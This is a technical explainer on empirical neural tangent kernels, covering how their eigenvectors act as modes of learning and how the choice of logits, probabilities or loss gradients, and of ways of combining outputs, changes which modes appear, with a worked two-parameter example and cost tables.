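# Output representation in empirical neural tangent kernels: logits, probabilities, loss gradients, and ways of combining outputs

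## What is an empirical neural tangent kernel, and what is a mode?

A neural tangent kernel measures the similarity between two inputs to a neural network. Two inputs are similar if changing the network's parameters to move its output on one also moves its output on the other. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the idea in *Neural Tangent Kernel* to describe how very wide networks train. The empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK, is the kernel computed from the actual weights of a finite network. Researchers have used it to predict the course of training and, more recently, to look for features that a trained network has learned. This search uses the kernel's eigenvectors. For a network with many outputs, the eigenvectors depend on which outputs researchers differentiate and how they combine them.

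### Logits, softmax and the residual

A classifier with C classes turns an input, such as an image, into C raw scores, the logits z₁, …, z_C. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_C))

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities, because adding a number c to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(c). The overall level of the logits therefore has no effect on the prediction, but a kernel built on logits still includes the gradient of that level.

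Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the logits is called the residual. It equals the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label, a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. If the first class is correct in the example above, the residual is (−0.335, 0.245, 0.090), and gradient descent pushes the first logit up and the other two down. The entries of a residual always sum to zero, so the loss itself does not push the overall level of the logits up or down.

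### The kernel of a network with one output

Now take a network with a single output f(x), as in regression, where the task is to predict a number. The network has P parameters, collected in a vector θ. Its parameter gradient at an input x, written ∇f(x), is the list of P derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. The kernel is the inner product of two such lists:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

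The kernel entry K(x, x′) measures how strongly a small training step on input x′ affects the output at another input x. Suppose gradient descent takes one step on x′ alone, with learning rate η, and let g be the derivative of the loss with respect to the output at x′. By the chain rule, the parameters change by −η g ∇f(x′). To first order in η, the output at x then changes by the inner product of ∇f(x) with that parameter change, which is −η g K(x, x′). If ∇f(x) and ∇f(x′) are perpendicular, the kernel entry is zero and the step leaves the output at x unchanged to first order.

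Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, is built around this one-step calculation and gives an example with handwritten digits from MNIST. After one deliberately large step on an image of a "4", the network's probabilities changed noticeably on an image of a "9", where the probability of "4" rose, and hardly at all on an image of a "0". The network had ten outputs, so similarity was measured by the size of a matrix instead of a single number, but the mechanism is the same.

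### Why eigenvectors are modes of learning

Training uses many inputs at once. For N training inputs the kernel values form an N by N matrix K, and each output feels the pushes on all N of them. Let the loss be half the sum of squared errors, and let e be the vector of N errors, each an output minus its target. The derivative of this loss with respect to an output is simply the error there. Adding up the one-step effects, and letting the steps become very small, gives

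de/dt = −η K e

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. Because K is symmetric it has N mutually perpendicular eigenvectors v₁, …, v_N, and because its entries are inner products none of the eigenvalues is negative. Any error vector is a sum of amounts c₁, …, c_N of these eigenvectors. If K stays fixed, the equation splits into N separate ones, with the solution

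cᵢ(t) = cᵢ(0) exp(−η λᵢ t)

With squared loss, each part of the error shrinks independently, at a rate set by its own eigenvalue. The eigenvectors of K are modes of learning, much as the independent patterns in which a string vibrates are called modes in physics. Under cross-entropy, the residual is not a linear function of the logits, so the modes no longer evolve independently.

Gradient descent takes steps of finite size, and each step multiplies the i-th part of the error by 1 − ηλᵢ (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019, *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*). With a learning rate η of 0.05, the part of the error with eigenvalue 10 halves at every step, while the part with eigenvalue 0.1 shrinks by only 0.5%.

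| Steps | Error left, eigenvalue 10 | Error left, eigenvalue 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99.5% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 96.6% |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 60.6% |
| 919 | effectively 0 | 1.0% |

A larger learning rate shrinks the error faster in modes with small eigenvalues, but above 0.2 the factor for the first mode falls below −1 and the error in that mode grows. The largest eigenvalue therefore limits how fast the network can learn the modes with small eigenvalues.

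Suppose two inputs have K(x₁, x₁) = K(x₂, x₂) = 5.05 and K(x₁, x₂) = 4.95, so that their gradients are almost the same. Their kernel has these two eigenvalues. The mode with eigenvalue 10 has equal values on both inputs, and the mode with eigenvalue 0.1 has opposite values. If the targets are 3 and 1 and both outputs start at 0, then after seven steps the outputs are about 2.02 and 1.95. Their average is already close to the targets' average of 2, but they differ by only about 0.07, while the targets differ by 2. Learning the rest of that difference will take hundreds more steps.

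Jacot and colleagues computed the leading modes for a batch of 512 MNIST digits, using a network with 10,000 units per hidden layer. The top three eigenvalues were 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. (They averaged the loss over the inputs instead of summing it, which divides every eigenvalue by N but doesn't change the eigenvectors. Eigenvalues from different papers can be compared only after checking which convention each paper uses.) The error along the first mode therefore decays about 42 times as fast as the error along the second. The first mode is also nearly constant, with almost the same value on every digit, so it barely helps to tell the digits apart. A large eigenvalue makes a pattern quick to learn, but whether the task needs that pattern depends on how much of the initial error lies along it.

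They then tested the decay law directly by setting the training target to the network's initial output plus half of the second mode. For this target, theory predicts that the output moves in a straight line to the target, at a rate set by the second eigenvalue. Networks with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units per layer all roughly followed that path, and the wider ones followed it more closely. The narrower ones converged faster than predicted, probably because their kernels grew during training.

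### Extending a mode to a new input

So far a mode is a list of N numbers, one for each input in the dataset. To call it a function one must say what value it takes elsewhere. Lin (2025), in *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, scores a new input x by summing the mode's values on the dataset, each weighted by the kernel between that input and x. On the original N inputs this sum equals the eigenvalue times the mode, by the definition of an eigenvector, so dividing by the eigenvalue makes the extension agree with the original list:

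vᵢ(x) = (1/λᵢ) × [K(x, x₁) vᵢ(x₁) + … + K(x, x_N) vᵢ(x_N)]

There is a good reason to choose this extension over some other way of interpolating. Lee and colleagues give the output of a network with a fixed kernel at an arbitrary input, at any time in training. Rewritten in terms of modes, their formula is

f(x, t) = f(x, 0) − Σᵢ cᵢ(0) (1 − exp(−ηλᵢt)) vᵢ(x)

with exactly these extended values vᵢ(x). When training removes one mode of the error on the dataset, the outputs at all other inputs move in proportion to the extended mode. The extension is what the network generalises from that mode.

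Dividing by the eigenvalue makes a mode's extension to new inputs very sensitive to small differences in the kernel when the eigenvalue is small. In the example with two inputs, suppose a third input has kernel values of 5.0 and 4.8 with them. The fast mode, which has the value 0.707 on both original inputs, extends to 0.693 on the new one. The slow mode, with values 0.707 and −0.707, extends to 1.414. If the 4.8 were 4.9, the fast mode's value on the new input would change by 0.007 and the slow mode's by 0.707. A mode with eigenvalue zero cannot be extended this way.

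### The infinite-width kernel and the kernel of a trained network

All the earlier formulas that involve time assume that K stays fixed. But K is computed from gradients, which depend on the parameters, and these change during training. For example, the two-parameter network f(x) = abx has the kernel (a² + b²)xx′. Training it from a = b = 0.1 until the slope ab equals 1 multiplies the kernel by 100.

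Jacot and colleagues proved that the difficulty disappears as the hidden layers of a suitably scaled network become infinitely wide. The kernel at initialisation then approaches a fixed function that depends on the architecture but not on the particular random weights, and it stays constant throughout training. In this limit, called the "lazy" regime, each weight moves by a vanishing amount, but together the weights change the output as much as the task requires. For finite networks of width n, Lee and colleagues proved that the kernel's drift is at most proportional to 1/√n. When they trained networks with three hidden layers on 128 MNIST images, the drift fell faster with width, closer to 1/n. They also found that a finite network's empirical kernel at initialisation predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did.

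Most networks that people want to interpret are not in this regime. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, trained networks with two hidden layers of 500 units each to separate odd digits from even ones. The networks learned much faster than they would have with the kernel frozen at its initial value. Scaling the frozen kernel up to the size of the final one did not close the gap, so the kernel's structure had changed as well as its size. It had become more aligned with the targets, meaning that it stretched the vector of labels more, relative to its overall size, than it had at the start. According to *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025), larger learning rates leave the leading eigenvectors of the final kernel more closely aligned with the target.

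The timing of the change also varies. Chiefa, Del Debbio and Kenway (2025), in *Quantitative Understanding of PDF Fits and their Uncertainties*, studied small networks that physicists fit to data on the inner structure of the proton. The kernel changed a great deal early in training, and some eigenvalues that started near zero grew. It then became roughly constant, and the fixed-kernel formulas worked from then on. But in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026), the leading eigenvectors for a network learning addition modulo 97 were still reorganising into wave patterns between updates 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was already flat for much of that time. The kernel may change less when a language model is fine-tuned. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that the kernel changes during fine-tuning but keeps a stable directional structure.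 Fine-tuning starts from a network that has already learned a great deal, so this is weak evidence about training from random weights.

For a trained network, the empirical kernel still gives the effect of the next small training step, because that calculation needs only the current weights. It does not give the history of training, and the theorems about infinite width do not imply that its leading modes are functions the network has learned to use. Zhao (2026) makes a more general point in *From Approximation to Emergence*, that a theorem about the lazy regime may explain why a wide network converges without explaining how it learns features. Lin, whose experiments search for features in the leading modes, states that the models are not lazy and calls the main hypothesis a "theoretically-motivated empirical conjecture". The conjecture must be judged by whether the modes match features that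 researchers can identify by other means.

### More than one output

A classifier has C logits, and each has its own parameter gradient. A step that pushes logit j at one input can move logit i at another, so the single number K(x, x′) becomes a C by C matrix with entries

Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = ∇fᵢ(x) · ∇fⱼ(x′)

For N inputs and C outputs, the result is an array with four indices, two for the inputs and two for the outputs, but an eigendecomposition needs a matrix. Arranging all the entries in an NC by NC matrix loses no information, but the matrix quickly becomes very large. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Mohamadi, Bae and Sutherland, 2023) puts its size at over 1.8 terabytes for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. Selecting or combining outputs gives a smaller N by N matrix, but its eigenvectors may not describe the same functions as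 those of the full matrix.

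## Which kernels can be built when a network has many outputs?

For each pair of inputs, a network with C outputs has a C by C matrix of kernel values. Researchers can keep the whole matrix, select one entry or add entries together. They can also differentiate probabilities or losses instead of logits.

### Kernels built on logits

The full kernel keeps every entry. Lin calls it the flattened eNTK. For N inputs it has NC rows and NC columns, one for each combination of an input and a logit:

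K[(x, i), (x′, j)] = ∇fᵢ(x) · ∇fⱼ(x′)

The full kernel is a grid of C² blocks, each N by N, where block Kᵢⱼ pairs logit i with logit j. Each eigenvector, or mode, has NC entries, one for each logit at each input. These modes govern training under squared loss, where the single-output equation de/dt = −η K e still holds if e lists the errors of all C logits on all N inputs.

The per-class kernel is one diagonal block, which pairs a single logit c with itself:

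K_c(x, x′) = ∇f_c(x) · ∇f_c(x′)

It is N by N, and a network has C of them. Each ignores the other logits.

The summed kernel adds the logits before differentiating. It is the ordinary single-output kernel of the function g = (f₁ + … + f_C)/√C:

K_sum(x, x′) = ∇g(x) · ∇g(x′)

Mohamadi and colleagues call this kernel the pseudo-NTK, or pNTK. Dividing the summed logits by √C makes it statistically the same as a per-class kernel at initialisation. At that point, each logit is computed from the last hidden layer with its own random weight vector, and the sum of C independent Gaussian vectors, divided by √C, has the same distribution as any one of them. This equivalence may not hold after training, because the weight vectors are no longer independent.

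The traced kernel takes the kernel of each logit first and then adds them:

K_tr(x, x′) = ∇f₁(x) · ∇f₁(x′) + … + ∇f_C(x) · ∇f_C(x′)

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the traced kernel as the inner product of two vectors, one for each input. Each vector stacks the C gradients at its input and so contains CP numbers. Their main version also divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so every input has similarity 1 with itself. This division generally changes the kernel's eigenvectors, unless the stacked vectors all have the same length.

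The names of these kernels often cause confusion, so a paper's formula is a safer guide than its terminology. Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, use "pseudo-NTK" for the kernel of any single number computed from the logits, which covers both the per-class and the summed kernel. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, define the kernel as a trace over outputs but use per-class kernels in their analysis.

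Each kernel defined here also has a layerwise version, which uses only the derivatives with respect to one layer's weights. Adding the layerwise kernels of all layers gives the kernel for the whole network.

### Kernels built on probabilities and losses

The probability kernel uses the gradients of the softmax probabilities. Its block for two inputs x and x′ is S(x) K(x, x′) S(x′), where K(x, x′) is the C by C matrix of logit kernel values. The matrix S(x) has pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ elsewhere, where pᵢ is the softmax probability of output i at x.

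S is the covariance matrix of a one-hot label sampled from the network's probabilities. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) uses the same matrix to work out how a training step changes the probabilities. Replacing S with its square root gives the Fisher-weighted kernel, named for its link to the Fisher information matrix.

The probability kernel is NC by NC, and a researcher can select outputs or take the trace over them, as with logits. But summing the outputs gives a kernel that is zero everywhere, because the probabilities at each input always add up to 1 and so their sum has zero gradient.

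Each entry of the N by N loss-gradient kernel is the inner product of two examples' loss gradients, r(x)ᵀ K(x, x′) r(x′), where r is the residual.

This formula follows from the chain rule because, as Mahowald and colleagues point out, a loss gradient is always a linear combination of logit gradients. With cross-entropy, the coefficients are the entries of the residual. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) uses a related kernel, the loss path kernel, which accumulates the same inner products over the whole course of training, whereas the loss-gradient kernel takes them at one set of network weights. Both kernels need a label for every input, so Engel and colleagues, who wanted to explain a network's decisions on unlabelled data, chose kernels built on logits.

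### Size and cost

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes, so its full kernel has 500,000 rows and 250 billion entries. At eight bytes per entry, it takes up 2 trillion bytes. If a terabyte is 2⁴⁰ bytes, this matches the "over 1.8 terabytes" that Mohamadi and colleagues report. An N by N kernel, which has one row per image, takes up 20 gigabytes.

The time to compute a kernel is spent on gradients and on the inner products between them. The gradient of one number takes one backward pass through the network, which takes about as long as running the network forward. If each backward pass takes time F, the full kernel needs NCF for its gradients, because it needs a pass for each of the C logits at each of the N inputs. It then needs an inner product of P numbers for every pair of gradients, which takes time proportional to N²C²P. The sum of the logits is a single number, so the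 summed kernel needs one pass per input and one inner product per pair of inputs. The traced kernel is as small as the summed kernel but still needs the separate gradients of all C logits. Engel and colleagues give the time formulas for the full, traced and summed kernels, and the same counting gives the formulas for the others.

| Kernel | Entries | Memory for CIFAR-10 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
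| Full | N²C² | 2,000 GB | NCF + N²C²P |
| Per-class, one logit | N² | 20 GB | NF + N²P |
| Per-class, all logits | N²C | 200 GB | NCF + N²CP |
| Summed | N² | 20 GB | NF + N²P |
| Traced | N² | 20 GB | NCF + N²CP |
| Probability | N²C² | 2,000 GB | NCF + N²C²P |
| Loss-gradient | N² | 20 GB | NF + N²P |

Novak and colleagues found faster ways to compute the full kernel. One of them multiplies the kernel by one unit vector after another, which replaces the compute-heavy inner products with extra passes through the network, for a total compute of N²CF. This saves time when a forward pass takes little compute compared with the number of parameters times the number of outputs. However, all N²C² entries of the kernel still have to be stored.

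For larger datasets, even an N by N kernel is too big. Mahowald and colleagues count 1.69 trillion entries for the 1.3 million images of ImageNet, or about 13.5 terabytes at eight bytes each. Combining outputs removes only the factor C, so they also reduce N by replacing the dataset with a much smaller synthetic one whose gradients span nearly the same space. This cuts the number of gradient computations by a factor of 20 to 100. Engel and colleagues reduce P by randomly projecting each gradient down to 10,240 numbers.

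A researcher who wants only the leading modes does not need to store the kernel. Let J be the matrix whose rows are the gradients, so that K = JJᵀ. Software can multiply a vector by Jᵀ and then by J without storing either matrix. Lin uses such products in the Lanczos algorithm, a standard method that finds the leading eigenvectors of a matrix from repeated multiplications, using 2k of them to approximate the top k modes. This avoids storing the gradients, which for 1,000 inputs, 100 outputs and 100 million parameters would fill 40,000 gigabytes, compared with 40 gigabytes for the full kernel at the same precision. The size of the full kernel is therefore a good reason to combine outputs when a method needs the whole matrix, for instance to invert it, but a weaker one when the aim is to look at a few dozen modes.

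### What the standard software computes

By default, Google's Neural Tangents library combines the logits by tracing over the last axis of the output, which holds the logits in a classifier, according to the documentation of *neural_tangents.empirical_ntk_fn*. According to the same documentation, this setting rests on assumptions that may hold only for infinitely wide networks. To get the full kernel, the user must set both "trace_axes" and "diagonal_axes" to be empty. Emptying "trace_axes" and listing the logit axis under "diagonal_axes" gives a separate kernel for each class.

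Google's *Source code for neural_tangents._src.empirical* (2019) shows that the function divides the trace by the number of outputs, C, so the "trace" it returns is the average of the per-class kernels, not their sum. This average has the same eigenvectors as the traced kernel defined above, but every eigenvalue is C times smaller. The library also has a function that multiplies a vector by the full kernel without building it, in about the time it takes to run one forward pass for each input in the two batches.

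PyTorch's tutorial *Neural Tangent Kernels* (2022) computes the full kernel by default. In its example, 20 training images, 5 test images and 10 logits give a 20 by 5 by 10 by 10 array. The "trace" option returns the sum of the per-class kernels, without dividing by C, and "diagonal" returns them separately. The tutorial recommends these options mainly when the entries that pair different logits are known to be close to zero.

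Two researchers who each report "the eNTK" of the same classifier may therefore have computed different kernels if one used Neural Tangents and the other used the PyTorch code. Even if both trace over the logits, the eigenvalues differ by a factor of C. Neither function has an option for the summed kernel, but a user can compute it by passing in a function that returns the sum of the logits divided by √C. Passing in the network with softmax applied gives the probability kernel.

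### How the modes of the kernels are related

All the smaller logit kernels can be computed from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the full one. Let its eigenvalues be a₁, a₂, … in decreasing order. Each eigenvector has length 1 and NC entries. Rearrange the k-th one as a table with a row for each input and a column for each logit, and call this table the mode matrix Uₖ. The eigendecomposition of the full kernel is then

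Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = Σₖ aₖ Uₖ(x, i) Uₖ(x′, j)

For the traced kernel, set j equal to i and add over all logits. The sum over i is a matrix product, so

K_tr = Σₖ aₖ Uₖ Uₖᵀ

Next take any weighted combination of the logits, v₁f₁ + … + v_C f_C, where the weights form a vector v of length 1. Its gradient is the same combination of the logit gradients, and its kernel is

K_v = Σₖ aₖ (Uₖv)(Uₖv)ᵀ

If v has a 1 in position c and zeros elsewhere, the kernel is the per-class kernel of logit c. If every entry of v is 1/√C, it is the summed kernel.

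In the formula for K_v, the vector Uₖv is the part of mode k that remains in the chosen combination of logits. If the mode raises one logit and lowers another by the same amount, Uₖv is zero for the summed kernel and the mode disappears, however large aₖ is. The remaining modes can shrink. They can also mix, because the vectors Uₖv for different k are not generally perpendicular, so the eigenvectors of K_v may be blends of several of them. For every k, the kth largest eigenvalue of K_v is never greater than aₖ.

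The traced kernel loses no mode completely. Each product UₖUₖᵀ has a trace of 1, so the eigenvalues of the traced kernel have the same total as those of the full kernel. But a single full mode can split into several traced modes. To see how, take four inputs and two patterns over them:

s = (1, 1, −1, −1)/2

t = (1, −1, 1, −1)/2

The vectors s and t have length 1 and are perpendicular. Suppose a network has a single parameter, and that over the four inputs the derivative of the first logit with respect to it is 2s and the derivative of the second is t. The full kernel has only one mode with a nonzero eigenvalue, which is 4 + 1 = 5, and the mode matrix has the columns 2s/√5 and t/√5. The traced kernel is 4ssᵀ + ttᵀ, which has two such modes, s with eigenvalue 4 and t with eigenvalue 1. The network cannot learn s and t separately, because its only parameter always moves the first logit along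 s and the second along t at the same time, but someone who saw only the traced kernel might conclude that it can.

A mode matrix contributes as many patterns to the traced kernel as its rank, the number of linearly independent columns it has. If every column is a multiple of the same pattern over the inputs, the rank is 1 and the full mode contributes only that pattern. If the rank is higher, the mode's eigenvalue is divided among several patterns. The traced kernel can also merge full modes. For example, if one full mode moves only the first logit along s and another moves only the second logit along s, the traced kernel combines them into a single mode. If the full kernel is separable, meaning that it factors into one kernel over inputs and one fixed matrix over outputs, its modes can be chosen so that each has a single pattern over the inputs. None of these modes splits, but the traced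 kernel still merges those that share a pattern.

Multiplying out the two sums in the definition of the summed kernel gives its relation to the traced kernel:

K_sum = K_tr/C + (1/C) Σ Kᵢⱼ, where the sum runs over all pairs of different logits i and j

The summed kernel is the average of the per-class kernels plus a contribution from the cross blocks, which pair different logits. With C classes there are C² − C cross blocks and C diagonal blocks, so ten classes give 90 cross blocks and 10 diagonal ones. Some descriptions in the literature omit the cross blocks. In a footnote, Novak and colleagues equate the kernel of the summed logits with the sum of the diagonal blocks, and Engel and colleagues describe both the summed and the traced kernel as sums over diagonal elements. For the summed kernel, this is correct only if the cross blocks sum to zero.

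If v is drawn at random, with all directions equally likely, the average of vᵢvⱼ is 1/C when i equals j and zero otherwise. The average of K_v is therefore the traced kernel K_tr divided by C, which is what Neural Tangents returns by default. The summed kernel is K_v for the direction that raises all logits equally, a change that leaves the softmax probabilities the same.

### A worked example

The following network is small enough to check by hand. It has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and two logits:

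f₁(x) = θ₁ s(x) + 2θ₂ t(x)

f₂(x) = −θ₁ s(x) + 2θ₂ t(x)

At each of the four inputs, the gradient with respect to (θ₁, θ₂) is (s, 2t) for the first logit and (−s, 2t) for the second. Changing θ₁ moves the logits in opposite directions, in proportion to s, and changing θ₂ moves them in the same direction, in proportion to t.

**Full kernel.** The derivatives of the eight outputs with respect to θ₂ form a vector that is 2t in both logits and has squared length 4 + 4 = 8. The derivatives with respect to θ₁ form a vector that is s in the first logit and −s in the second, with squared length 2. The two vectors are perpendicular, so they are the kernel's modes, and their squared lengths, 8 and 2, are the eigenvalues. The mode matrices, with one column per logit, are (t, t)/√2 and (s, −s)/√2.

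**Per-class kernels.** Each logit has the same kernel, ssᵀ + 4ttᵀ, because the minus sign in the second logit cancels in products of its gradients. The modes are t with eigenvalue 4 and s with eigenvalue 1.

The traced kernel is the sum of the two per-class kernels, 2ssᵀ + 8ttᵀ, which has eigenvalues 8 and 2. The "trace" option in the PyTorch tutorial would return this matrix, and Neural Tangents would return half of it, with eigenvalues 4 and 1.

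The logits sum to 4θ₂t(x), which does not depend on θ₁. Dividing this sum by √2 gives a **summed kernel** of 8ttᵀ, which has no term in s. The relation between the summed and traced kernels gives the same result. Half the traced kernel is ssᵀ + 4ttᵀ, the cross blocks add −ssᵀ + 4ttᵀ, and the terms in s cancel.

**Probability kernel.** When both parameters are zero, each probability is one half. The entries of S are 1/4 on the diagonal and −1/4 elsewhere, so the gradient of p₁ is a quarter of the difference between the two logit gradients, which is (s/2, 0), and the gradient of p₂ is (−s/2, 0). The only mode is s with opposite signs in the two probabilities, with eigenvalue 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5.

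**Loss-gradient kernel.** Let the labels follow the sign of s, so that the first two inputs belong to class 1 and the last two to class 2. For an input in class 1, the residual is (−1/2, 1/2) and the loss gradient is (−s(x), 0), which equals (−1/2, 0) because s(x) = 1/2. For an input in class 2, the residual and s both change sign, so the loss gradient is the same. All sixteen entries of the kernel are therefore 1/4, and the only mode with a nonzero eigenvalue is a constant vector, with eigenvalue 1.

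| Kernel | Size | First mode (eigenvalue) | Second mode (eigenvalue) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 8 by 8 | t in both logits (8) | s, with opposite signs in the two logits (2) |
| Per-class | 4 by 4 | t (4) | s (1) |
| Traced | 4 by 4 | t (8) | s (2) |
| Summed | 4 by 4 | t (8) | none |
| Probability | 8 by 8 | s, with opposite signs in the two probabilities (0.5) | none |
| Loss-gradient | 4 by 4 | constant (1) | none |

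In the table, s is the pattern that separates the classes. It is the second mode of the traced and per-class kernels, but they do not show that s moves the two logits in opposite directions. The summed kernel does not contain s. The loss-gradient kernel depends on s, but its mode is constant because every example pushes θ₁ in the same direction. If the labels followed t instead, the same weights would give the loss-gradient kernel the mode (1, −1, −1, 1)/2, which is neither s nor t.

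The example also shows a risk of substituting the summed kernel for the full one. Mohamadi and colleagues do this by putting a copy of the summed kernel in every diagonal block and zeros elsewhere, which amounts to training a separate classifier for each class. Here the substitute has eigenvalue 8 for t in either logit alone, and so also for t with opposite signs in the two logits. The full kernel has eigenvalue zero for that last pattern, so the substitute would predict fast learning of a pattern that this network cannot learn.

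All four logit kernels have t as their leading mode. This mode adds the same number to both logits of an input, which leaves the softmax predictions unchanged. Cross-entropy training also never changes θ₂, because the entries of a residual sum to zero and their contributions to the gradient for θ₂ cancel. Under squared loss on the logits, t in both logits would be the pattern the network learns fastest.

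## When do all the choices give the same modes?

The choice between logit kernels makes no difference to the patterns over inputs when the full kernel is separable. In that case one N by N matrix A and one C by C matrix B determine every entry:

Kᵢⱼ(x, x′) = A(x, x′) Bᵢⱼ

The matrix A compares inputs, and B describes how a step on one logit moves the others. B is the same for every pair of inputs. A network with random weights and a wide last hidden layer nearly satisfies this condition, and some single layers of trained networks satisfy it exactly.

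### Separable kernels

The per-class kernel of logit c is B_cc A, the traced kernel is (B₁₁ + … + B_CC) A, and the summed kernel is bA, where b is the sum of all the entries of B divided by C. Each kernel is A multiplied by a number, which rescales the eigenvalues but does not change the eigenvectors.

The exception is when the factor multiplying A is zero. For example, if a network's logits always add up to zero, the summed kernel is zero and has no modes, but the traced kernel still has all the modes of A.

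The full kernel contains the same patterns, but each of its modes pairs an eigenvector of A with an eigenvector of B, and the mode's eigenvalue is the product of their eigenvalues. Suppose A has the patterns s and t with eigenvalues 10 and 2, and B has eigenvalues 3 and 1. The full kernel then has eigenvalues 30, 10, 6 and 2. Its first two modes both have the pattern s, in different combinations of logits. The pattern t first appears in the third mode, whereas it is the second mode of the traced kernel. A researcher who compared only the top two modes of each kernel would see a disagreement that arises only because the full kernel repeats each pattern.

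*Kernels for Vector-Valued Functions* (2011), a review of kernels with several outputs, gives the identity matrix as the simplest choice of B. A step on one logit then leaves the others unchanged. Every eigenvalue of A appears C times in the full kernel, and s paired with any combination of logits is an eigenvector. With ten classes, an eigenvalue solver has to return ten perpendicular combinations for s, and any ten are equally valid. It may return one mode per class or ten blends of all the classes, but either way the result carries no information about the classes. The Lanczos algorithm, started from a single vector and run in exact arithmetic, finds only one mode for each repeated eigenvalue and misses the other nine.

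Separability is sufficient for agreement but not necessary. The full kernel of the two-parameter network in the previous section is the sum of two separable parts but is not itself separable. The first part is ssᵀ paired with a matrix over the logits that has 1 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere, and the second is 4ttᵀ paired with a matrix of ones. The per-class and traced kernels still have the same modes because each matrix has equal diagonal entries, but the summed kernel does not contain s.

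A fixed B is a strong restriction. *Entangled Kernels* (2021) points out that such a matrix acts on the outputs independently of the input, so a separable kernel has difficulty capturing relations between inputs and outputs. For example, an image classifier might couple its "cat" and "dog" logits strongly on pictures of animals and hardly at all on pictures of trucks, and no separable kernel can represent this difference.

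### Why wide random networks come close

Most classifiers end in a linear layer, f(x) = W h(x), where h(x) is the vector of n features in the last hidden layer and W is a C by n matrix of weights. The kernel of such a network is the sum of two parts, one from W and one from the parameters that determine h.

The derivative of logit i with respect to the weights in row i of W is h(x), and its derivative with respect to every other row is zero. The last layer therefore contributes h(x) · h(x′) when i equals j and nothing otherwise. The parameters of the earlier layers reach the logits only through the features. By the chain rule, their contribution is W K_h(x, x′) Wᵀ, where K_h(x, x′) is the n by n kernel of the features themselves. Adding the two gives

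K(x, x′) = W K_h(x, x′) Wᵀ + (h(x) · h(x′)) I

This formula is exact for any weights and any width, as long as no other layer shares W. A bias on each logit adds 1 to the coefficient of I. The same step applies to K_h, with extra factors for the slope of the activation function, so the formula can be applied recursively down through the layers.

The last layer's part already has the identity as its output factor. The other part approaches a multiple of the identity when W is random. Let the entries of W be independent, with mean zero and variance 1/n, and let wᵢ be row i. Entry (i, j) of W K_h Wᵀ is wᵢᵀ K_h wⱼ. Its average over W is the trace of K_h divided by n when i = j, and zero otherwise, because different rows are independent and have mean zero.

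The cross entries are zero only on average. With Gaussian weights, their typical size relative to the diagonal entries is

‖K_h‖ / trace(K_h)

where ‖K_h‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If K_h is a multiple of the identity, so that every feature can move separately, this ratio is 1/√n. If the parameters can move the features in only one direction, the ratio is 1 and extra width does nothing. So the result depends on many features being able to move independently, as well as on there being many features.

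With ten classes, there are nine cross entries for every diagonal entry. When K_h is a multiple of the identity, the combined norm of the cross entries is about √(9/n) times that of the diagonal entries, which is 30% for a width n of 100 and 3% for a width of 10,000. With C classes the ratio is about √((C − 1)/n), so a width that is ample for ten classes may be far too small for thousands. When C is larger than n, W K_h Wᵀ has rank at most n and cannot approach a multiple of the identity. Language models often have more output tokens than features. For example, Gemma-3-270M, the small model in Lin's experiments, has 640 features before its output layer and 262,144 possible output tokens.

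Width has to be large compared with depth, because each hidden layer adds random cross entries to the kernel of the layer above it, and these errors accumulate. According to *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), the leading fluctuations in a finite network scale with the ratio of depth to width. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) shows that in fully connected ReLU networks that are both deep and wide, the kernel remains random instead of settling to a fixed function.

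In *Correlation flow governs learning at criticality*, Combette, Pustelnik and Venaille (2026) studied how the number of outputs, C, affects the kernel of networks with a critical initialisation, which lets differences between inputs survive through many layers. In the limit of infinite width followed by infinite depth, the full kernel becomes the Kronecker product of a matrix of correlations between inputs and the identity over outputs. Each input pattern then has a C-dimensional space of modes with "no preferred direction". At finite width n and depth L, with Gaussian weights, the eigenvalues of each C by C block have a spread proportional to √(CL/n).

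With orthogonal weights, which make the rows of each weight matrix perpendicular, the spread is proportional to √(C/(nL)) and so shrinks with depth. In the last-layer recursion, if K_h is a multiple of the identity, the cross entries are multiples of the inner products between rows of W. These are zero when the rows are perpendicular, which may be why orthogonal weights help. Combette and colleagues checked both formulas on sine-activated networks 1,024 units wide and 1,024 layers deep, with 1 to 1,024 outputs. The measured spreads followed the predictions, although with Gaussian weights they deviated once the depth was close to the width.

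### Three theorems about the summed kernel

Mohamadi and colleagues used the recursion to justify substituting copies of the summed kernel for the full one. Write w̄ for the sum of the rows of W divided by √C. The summed kernel is then

K_sum(x, x′) = w̄ᵀ K_h(x, x′) w̄ + h(x) · h(x′)

The last layer contributes the same term, h(x) · h(x′), to the full kernel and to its substitute, so all the error comes from the layers below. At initialisation, w̄ has the same distribution as any single row of W, so w̄ᵀ K_h w̄ is close to each diagonal entry of W K_h Wᵀ for the reason given above.

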